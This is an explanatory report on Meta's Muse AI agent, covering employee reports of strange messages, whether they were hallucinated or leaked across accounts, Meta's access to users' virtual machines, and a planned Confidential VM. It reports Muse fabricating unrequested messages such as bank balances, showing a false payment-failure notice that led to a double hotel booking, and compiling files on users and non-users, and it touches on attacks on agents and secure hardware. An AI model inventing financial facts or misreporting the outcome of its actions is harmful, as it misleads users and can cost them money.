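Muse probably invented most of the strange messages employees reported that autumn. But Meta has said only that "many" were invented, and Reuters could not establish whether any contained another user's data. Making things up is a common fault of language models, but showing someone a stranger's bank balance would undermine Meta's central promise to keep users' data separate.

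### The messages

One employee's Muse regularly sent him weather and tide information for fishing. Paul reports that in November it also sent a message that began "BTW, two bank updates" and gave a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. The employee wrote that he had never shared his bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he was afraid it was sending him somebody else's information.

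Other employees got messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. According to Constantin, Muse also offered to message a seller about a coffee table, and the employee who received the offer said it was "not my conversation". Ma reports that a conversation about picking up a coffee table raised concern over a "possible cross-account context leak", meaning that text from one person's account may have got into the material the model was using for someone else's.

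Many of these messages read like replies to queries that the users had never submitted, according to a line from Reuters' article that a reader quoted on the social network Mastodon (Waldvogel, 2026).

Paul describes the balances employees received as "not theirs", which makes it unlikely that Muse read them in bank alerts on the employees' own phones, much as it apparently found the Signal message. The main remaining possibilities are that Muse leaked someone else's balances or invented them.

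### The explanation from Meta's team

In early November, a member of Meta's superintelligence team replied to employees in the internal group where they report problems. He said that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and that the agent appeared to be hallucinating messages, or making them up, in response to those prompts.

Neither Constantin nor Ma gives the wording of these prompts, but they could plausibly cause this. Between sessions, the model has no user question to answer, so Muse's software has to start it, perhaps with an instruction to tell the user something useful. If the agent's only information about its user is that they like fishing, and it has already sent the tide times, it may have nothing left to report. The model still generates whatever text seems likely to come next, and a bank update is a plausible message from a personal assistant.

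This could also explain the replies to queries nobody submitted. Developers train chat models largely on exchanges in which a person asks for something and the model answers. When an automatic prompt replaces the person's message, the model may write an answer as if the person had asked a question.

The exact amounts are weak evidence for either explanation. A model can invent "$2,722.58" as easily as "about $2,700", even though a sum that includes the cents looks more like a real record.

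In the summer of 2026 or later, canardleteer, a user of the AI coding tool Cursor, reported a similar problem in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*. The tool had picked up what looked like another person's work. It was in Chinese, concerned a website project and included a folder name from a Mac, although canardleteer was using Linux. A reply on Cursor's forum said that no data had leaked and that the model had generated unrelated content. Like Meta's employees, canardleteer had to take this on trust. If the reply is right, a model can invent details that seem to belong to another user, including the name of their home folder.

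The member of Meta's team also wrote that the hallucinations "bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security, and that some people had received updates on their Bitcoin balances. The fishing message fits this pattern well and the coffee table less so, though a model could easily invent that too. Reports would lean towards uncomfortable topics whatever the cause, since few employees would post about a dull message.

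### Who confirmed it

All the support for this explanation seems to come from Meta. The team member was well placed to know, but Constantin and Ma both report him saying only that the agent *appeared* to be hallucinating. That sounds more like something he inferred from the pattern of the messages than something he found by tracing each one.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Paul that "many" of the messages employees had flagged as possible account mix-ups were hallucinations, and that Meta had already dealt with them. He didn't explain what the rest were.

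Ma goes further and writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but doesn't say who confirmed this, for which messages or on what evidence. The confirmation can't have come from Paul's investigation, which couldn't settle the question. It most likely came from Meta, whose spokesperson Ma quotes on other points, in which case the claim again rests on the company's word.

The difference between "many" and "all" matters because even one real leak would be serious. Suppose Meta had checked ten messages and was 95% sure, independently, that each was invented. The chance that all ten were invented would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

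Roberts said Meta had addressed the problem but didn't describe the fix, which could have helped show whether Muse invented the messages or leaked them from other accounts. If Meta changed only the wording of the prompts and the messages stopped, invention would be more likely, because new wording wouldn't repair a fault that sends data to the wrong account. If Meta switched the prompts off altogether, we would learn much less, because that would stop Muse's unprompted messages whether their contents were invented or leaked.

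### How to tell a leak from an invention

The two explanations predict different things, and Meta could check most of them:

| What to check | If it was a leak | If it was an invention |
|---|---|---|
| The two bank balances | One user had both balances at about that time | No user had both |
| The request sent to the model | It contains another user's data, or the response was for a different request | It contains only the employee's own data and Meta's prompt |
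| The coffee table | Another user was trying to buy one | No matching conversation exists |
| The same prompts, run on a test system with no other users | The strange messages stop | Similar messages keep appearing |

The two balances together are an unusually good test for a leak. Suppose a million Muse users had accounts at both companies, and each balance was equally likely to be any of the million amounts, in whole cents, up to $10,000. About one user would match the Capital One balance by chance, but the chance that any user would match both is about one in a million (10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶). A coincidence is more likely in practice, because real balances are less evenly spread and Meta would have to search several days' records, but a user who matched both would still be overwhelming evidence of a leak.

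Finding no match would be weaker evidence that Muse invented the balances, because the model could have combined two people's data, or the search could have missed the email the balances came from. They could also have come from a test account that Meta's engineers had filled with fictional money, which would still be a mix-up between accounts.

The requests sent to the model and its responses would therefore be better evidence, if Meta keeps them. If the request that produced the fishing message contained no balances but the response did, the model made them up.

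Outsiders can do much less. A researcher could open 100 Muse accounts, put a unique phrase in each and wait for one of the phrases to appear in another of the 100. But Muse had 2.5 million users on one day in October, so if a message from a test account went to a random active user, it would have only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of reaching another test account.

Researchers could open and read the shared chats they found in October, so there was no question of whether a model had invented the contents. Reuters had no such confirmation for the employees' messages, which makes them weaker evidence.

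### Where accounts could mix

Each user has a separate virtual machine, but the data passes through services that many users share, so it could leak without anyone breaking out of a machine. This design makes the faults described here possible, but nobody has reported them in Muse.

The model runs outside the users' machines, and to save money, companies commonly process many people's requests at once on one model server. The server's software has to return each response to the machine that sent the request. If it mixed up two machines, an employee could get a complete message that the model had written for someone else, such as an answer about a coffee table.

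Data could also get mixed up before it reaches the model. Microsoft's *MCP10*, a guide to a security risk in systems that connect AI models to other software, gives a hypothetical example. A sales representative at one company asks for a summary of upcoming deals, and a fault attaches that company's data to another company's session. When someone at the second company later makes an unrelated request, they get the first company's customer names and prices. The model may be working correctly, because it cannot detect that the text it received belongs to someone else.

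A third place where a mix-up could happen is delivery. Muse's apps connect directly to the user's virtual machine, which leaves less room for error, but phone notifications normally go through Apple's or Google's servers, and WhatsApp messages go through WhatsApp's. If Meta's records linked a phone to the wrong account, a message meant for one user would go to another.

Any of these faults could let a stranger read a user's bank balance. Meta's launch-day promise that "no one else's agent can reach" the user's Muse could still be literally true, because the stranger's agent would have received the data from a shared service without reaching the user's Muse.

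Invention is still the better explanation for most of the messages. It requires only a prompt that triggers language models' well-known tendency to make things up, whereas a leak requires a serious fault in software that Meta had strong reasons to get right. A leak in a shared service should also have affected the public, who far outnumber Meta's employees, unless only the employee versions had the fault. But a lack of public complaints would be only modest evidence against a leak, because the public has no internal group whose posts a reporter can read.

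### Why an invented balance still does harm

An invented balance doesn't expose anyone's account, but the person who receives it can't tell whether it came from a real one. The employee with the fishing forecasts was suspicious because he had never connected a bank. Someone who had connected one would have little reason to doubt the figure, and might spend money they didn't have or panic about money that seemed to be missing.

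A false message about a payment has caused trouble for at least one user. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* is a journalist's account of using Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary in French, Muse displayed an error message saying that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff had to cancel one to spare the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees.

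The error message may have come from a fault in the payment process rather than from the model. Either way, a user who believes a payment has failed will probably try to pay again.

An agent can also act on information it invented. If Muse saved the false Schwab balance in its memory, it might later tell the user that they could afford a holiday. If the employee had accepted the offer about the coffee table, Muse might have written to a real seller about a deal that never existed. An approval request wouldn't help much in that case, since the user would already have agreed.

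False alarms also make real leaks harder to find. Suppose employees report 1,000 strange messages and one contains another user's data. An engineer who assumes they are all hallucinations will be right 99.9% of the time but miss the only leak.

Meta could prevent many of these messages without settling the dispute. Before Muse sends a bank balance, ordinary software could check that the agent had just retrieved that figure from an account the user had connected. The fishing message would have failed this check whether the balances belonged to another customer or Muse invented them. Sentinel, as Meta describes it, checks what the agent tries to do on the internet, so Meta would probably need a separate check for what Muse tells its user.

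## Can Meta read what is in a user's virtual machine?

Meta can technically read what is in a user's virtual machine, but its policy forbids this. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs confirmed both points to Wired at launch, according to SiliconANGLE. Whenever Muse works, Meta's systems also handle some of the user's data outside the machine, even if nobody looks inside the machine. Meta has promised a Confidential VM that even Meta couldn't read, but no public report up to early December 2026 describes its release.

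### Why Meta could look

Muse's barriers protect users from each other and from their own agents, but not from Meta. Meta runs the hypervisor, and a hypervisor can normally read the memory of the virtual machines it manages.

Meta also controls the storage. It moved Adwankar's files to a new virtual machine during an update, which suggests that Meta's systems can unlock them without the user's help. Encrypting the disks would prevent a thief from reading a stolen disk, but it would not prevent Meta from reading the files if Meta had the key.

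Meta has ordinary reasons to want access to users' virtual machines, such as repairing a broken machine or investigating an attack. But a curious employee or a hacker with an employee's login could misuse that access, and a court could order Meta to hand over files it can read. Zuckerberg seems to have had such orders in mind in his August essay, which promised a private mode in which Meta and other providers "cannot see or grant access to your information" (quoted in Fried, 2026, *Meta's new motto*).

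How well a policy works depends heavily on how many people could break it. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 2% with 20 people and about 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a user would want to know how many employees can open a machine and whether Meta records it when they do.

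Meta's internal access controls have failed before. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Meta left data from employees' laptops, which may have included keystrokes and screen contents, open to anyone at the company. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Gizmodo reports that in another case, an employee followed an AI agent's advice and accidentally gave unauthorized colleagues access to company and user data for about two hours.

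Neither case involved Muse, and nobody has reported that Meta's staff read a Muse user's files. But both cases seem to have been accidents, which a policy against looking at users' files does little to prevent.

### What there is to read

Muse's machine can reveal more about someone than their mailbox does, because Muse organises what it learns. Booth (2026), writing for Time magazine in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, examined the agent's internal instructions and found that Muse keeps files that map users and the people they know, including people who don't use it. Bradbury (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI files away your friendships, arguments, and secrets*, explains that the instructions tell Muse to refresh these files every hour. The files can record how a user met someone and any arguments or tensions in a group of friends. Muse also reviews recent conversations each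 night, partly to learn when a nudge is most likely to get the user's attention.

An assistant needs some of this information. For example, knowing that two guests have fallen out helps it plan a dinner party. But Muse may have written that down in a short file, where someone looking for it could find it much faster than by reading ten years of email.

Bradbury also cites a study by the privacy company Surfshark, which found that Muse's App Store listing includes 31 of Apple's 35 types of data. One is "Sensitive Info", which covers things like religion, pregnancy and sexual orientation. The listing covers what the app may collect, so it doesn't show that Meta has all of this data about any one user.

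### What leaves the machine

Sheasha writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of the virtual machine when it needs to for inference and telemetry.

*Inference* is the work the language model does to produce a response. Because the model runs outside the user's virtual machine, Muse has to send out the text it is working on. If someone asks Muse to explain a letter from a hospital, the letter goes to the model. "Limited" is accurate in that Muse doesn't send the whole disk, but it does send whatever the user currently cares about. Over a few months, a large share of a person's email could pass through the model.

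How much an intruder could get from Meta's servers depends on how long Meta keeps those requests. If the servers delete each request after responding, the intruder would get only the requests in progress. If they keep requests for a month, the intruder could get a month of the user's letters without touching the user's virtual machine.

Telemetry is less revealing, but it can still disclose something about the user. A record that a connector to a fertility app failed at 2 a.m. contains no message, but it suggests that the user has the app.

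Data can leave in other ways too:

- The human contractors who placed some of Muse's calls must have had some information about the task. Nobody can move a patient's appointment without at least the patient's name.
- Muse's main browser runs on a separate machine, which has to process the pages Muse visits.
- Booth reports that the agent's instructions have it share anonymised insights across the Muse system. An insight about which airline gives refunds by phone is harmless. One about a rare illness in a small town might identify the patient.

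Meta says it doesn't share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems. This promise limits how Meta uses the data but doesn't prevent Meta from reading it. Meta could also learn about some purchases from shops, many of which report their sales to Meta to measure how well their adverts work.

### Using Muse through WhatsApp

Unlike a message in Muse's own apps, one sent through WhatsApp has to go through WhatsApp's system before it reaches the user's virtual machine.

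The other end of a WhatsApp chat with Muse is a computer that Meta controls, though people may expect extra privacy there because WhatsApp encrypts personal chats from end to end. Meta's older assistant, Meta AI, has a similar limitation. *What WhatsApp’s “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does* explains that when someone asks Meta AI a question in a chat, end-to-end encryption doesn't cover that part of the conversation and Meta can use it for training.

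Businesses can exchange WhatsApp messages with customers through a standard service called the Cloud API. According to Meta's developer guide *Data Privacy & Security*, this service manages the encryption keys on the business's behalf and can keep messages for up to 30 days. Meta may have built a different route for Muse, but if Muse uses the Cloud API, a copy of a message could stay outside the virtual machine for weeks, even if the user told Muse to forget it right away.

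### Training by default

Meta trains its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out in the settings, as Fried and the Freedom of the Press Foundation both note. Meta says it first removes "critical personally identifying information".

Removing names and account numbers helps but can't make every conversation anonymous. "My sister, the only vet on the island, is leaving her husband" contains no name, but her neighbours would know who she was. The word "critical" also suggests that Meta leaves in details it considers less important.

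"Interactions" is also a broad word. It could mean only what the user types to Muse, or it could include the emails and web pages Muse reads while it works. The difference matters because most of the text in a mailbox was written by people who never agreed to let Meta use it. Walsh (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, claims that Meta also trains on what the agent does, but Walsh is a harsh critic of the product and the claim needs better evidence.

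A decent argument for training on real use is that a model learns to handle awkward booking sites and hostile emails better from real examples than from invented ones, which benefits everyone who uses Muse. The argument is weaker as a reason to turn training on by default, because most people never change a default setting. Meta introduced Muse as a "secure, private personal AI agent", and users who believed that description might not think to look for the setting.

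Even if a user opts out, Muse still has to send the hospital letter to the model to get an explanation of it. And if Meta trained a model on a conversation before the user opted out, it can't easily remove what the model learned.

### How the Confidential VM would work

According to Meta's launch post, a key that only the user holds would encrypt the entire Confidential VM, including conversations with Muse. Moxie Marlinspike, who got an early version of Hatch to reveal a password, is working with Meta on the Confidential VM.

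Encrypting the files isn't enough, because a computer has to decrypt data to work on it, and the hypervisor could then read it from memory. Confidential computing solves this by having the processor encrypt everything a protected virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. If the hypervisor reads that memory, it gets scrambled data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* quotes the industry's definition of confidential computing as protecting data in use by performing the computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment", or TEE.

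Meta has described the aims of such a system in a white paper on Private Processing, which it built earlier for AI features in WhatsApp. The environment should hide data from the host's operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access to the hardware. For Muse, that list would include nearly everyone at Meta who could look inside a user's virtual machine today.

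The memory key is temporary, so it can't protect files that have to survive a restart. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that stored data needs a separate, long-lived secret. In Muse's case this would be the user's key, kept on the user's own device. The device must not hand the key to just any computer that asks for it, so it first needs proof of what that computer is running. Getting this proof is called remote attestation, and it usually works like this:

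1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs a report containing the measurement. It uses a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for, so nobody should be able to forge the report without that key.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of the versions Meta has published.
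4. If they match, the phone sends the user's key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine, which can then unlock its files.

Muse could still work while its user slept, because a running machine would keep the key in its protected memory. After a restart or an update, it might have to wait for the phone to supply the key. Someone who lost the key without a backup would lose everything on the machine, because Meta couldn't recover it.

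### What attestation proves

Attestation proves which program is running, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe. If the published version of Muse contained code that sent a copy of every file to Meta, the measurement would still match and the phone would release the key.

Someone therefore has to examine the program. Meta plans to give selected security firms the source code for regular audits, publish the finished program files and keep a transparency log, which is a public list of released versions. People can notice additions to the log, and entries are hard to remove secretly. If users' phones accept only versions on the list, Meta can't quietly give one person a special version that spies on them. According to NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Meta hired to assess WhatsApp's system, the American company Cloudflare maintains the log for that system. This is better than having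 Meta keep it alone.

*Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) points out that transparency doesn't ensure security, since researchers have found serious flaws in software whose code anyone could read. But it argues that openness is much better than trusting a company, because more people can look for flaws. Meta's plan is only partly open, because the public would get the program files while the source code would go to firms Meta selected.

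An auditor also has to know that the source code produces the program Meta runs, because otherwise Meta could show auditors clean code and run something slightly different. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), the report of another outside audit, found that reviewers could not reproduce the image of WhatsApp's protected machine, which made independent review harder.

### What the Confidential VM would leave open

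**The model runs on servers outside the virtual machine.** Securing the virtual machine would achieve little if Muse then sent the hospital letter to a server that Meta could read. Meta's promise that even it could not access a user's conversations can be true only if the model's servers have the same kind of protection.

Meta has already built something like this for WhatsApp, whose Private Processing runs a model on protected processors from AMD and protected graphics chips from Nvidia. Extending it to Muse would be a much bigger job, because summarising a batch of messages takes one request, while an agent may send hundreds of long requests for a single task. Auditors would also need to check that the phone or the virtual machine verifies the model's servers. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system did not verify the attestation of its graphics chips.

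Meta could also read Muse's WhatsApp messages before they reached the locked virtual machine if the messages went through a service that held the encryption keys.

**The protection depends on many small details.** Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that trusted execution environments (TEEs) "aren't a silver bullet". The audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the protected machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken the measurement. A malicious operator could have used those settings to load code that read users' messages without changing the measurement.

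Another flaw was that the measurement didn't cover the tables that tell a virtual machine what hardware it has. The hypervisor supplied these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device and used it to copy data out of protected memory. WhatsApp also didn't require a fresh report for each connection, so an attacker who had once stolen a machine's session keys could have kept reusing an old report.

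Meta patched all the flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy, and it deserves credit for hiring auditors before the launch and letting the results become public. But those flaws were in a system that mainly had to process messages and return a result. The Confidential VM would also have to browse the web, install software and run unattended for months.

**Someone with physical access to a server can attack it.** In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recovered secret keys from protected machines with Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports.

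Such attacks are usually a minor worry for cloud customers, because a stranger can't walk into a data centre and open a server. But the Confidential VM is meant to protect users from Meta, and Meta owns the servers. A rogue technician would need time, skill and a way past the guards, and could attack only a few machines at once. Reading users' files would still be far harder than it is now, though "not even Meta can access it" would slightly exaggerate the protection.

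The attacker may not need one of Meta's servers. Trail of Bits found that attestation in WhatsApp's system wasn't tied to Meta's machines. Anyone who could redirect a user's connection might have sent it to a genuine AMD machine in their own laboratory, where they could attach any equipment to it.

Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author strongly supports confidential computing, describes a record of vulnerabilities in the technology that grows every year. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises users to adopt it only where the expected benefits justify the cost, and to account for the remaining risks. Using it for Muse passes this test fairly easily, because without it Meta could open the user's virtual machine.

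**A confidential virtual machine wouldn't stop the agent from making mistakes.** Encryption would keep Meta out, but Muse has to be able to read the files, so a hijacked Muse could still send them to a stranger. Meta might also find it harder to notice or investigate an attack on a machine it couldn't inspect. NebuSec's malicious web page would probably have worked just as well on a confidential machine, because the browser and kernel flaws it used were inside the virtual machine.

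### Release and audits

Meta said in September that the Confidential VM would arrive "later this year". Fried called it "soon-to-be-available" on 25 September, and Bradbury, citing Time, wrote on 8 October that it wasn't available yet. As of 5 December, Meta had 26 days left to release it by the end of the year.

No outside audit of the Confidential VM has appeared. The WhatsApp audits are evidence of how Meta builds such systems and responds to criticism, but they don't cover Muse. Until there is something to examine, the Confidential VM shouldn't count as a protection Muse's users have.

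### Does the user have to trust Meta?

For now, Meta argues that users have good reasons to trust it. The company was open about being able to read the data, lets people opt out of training, and keeps Muse's data away from its advertising systems. Axios notes that Meta offers more privacy options with Muse than with its earlier AI products. Meta also hopes to earn money from Muse through small transaction fees, which would give it less reason to study people's conversations than advertising does. And if Meta only wanted the data, it would have little reason to build a version of Muse that it couldn't read.

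Privacy advocates doubt that Meta has earned this trust. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users (Fortune, 2025). In 2019, Facebook was also found to have paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats (Fortune, 2025). The company replied that those users had opted in, and it paused the practice. Its answer to complaints about Muse's permissions is similar and has the same weakness.

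Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, adds in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" can mislead people. A human agent, such as a lawyer, often has a duty to act in the client's interest, but an AI agent has no such duty, and Muse's users depend on what Meta decides to build.

The advocates' argument about trust would be much weaker if Meta released a Confidential VM that covered the model and passed independent audits, because users could then rely on evidence about the machine instead of Meta's good behaviour. Their argument about collection would still apply. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told Fried that confidential processing doesn't solve "embedded surveillance systems". He was talking about Meta's devices with cameras and microphones, but the point also applies to Muse's files on other people. If Muse has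 a file on a user's sister, who has never installed it, a key that only the user holds would keep Meta from reading the file, but the sister still couldn't see it, correct it or have it deleted.
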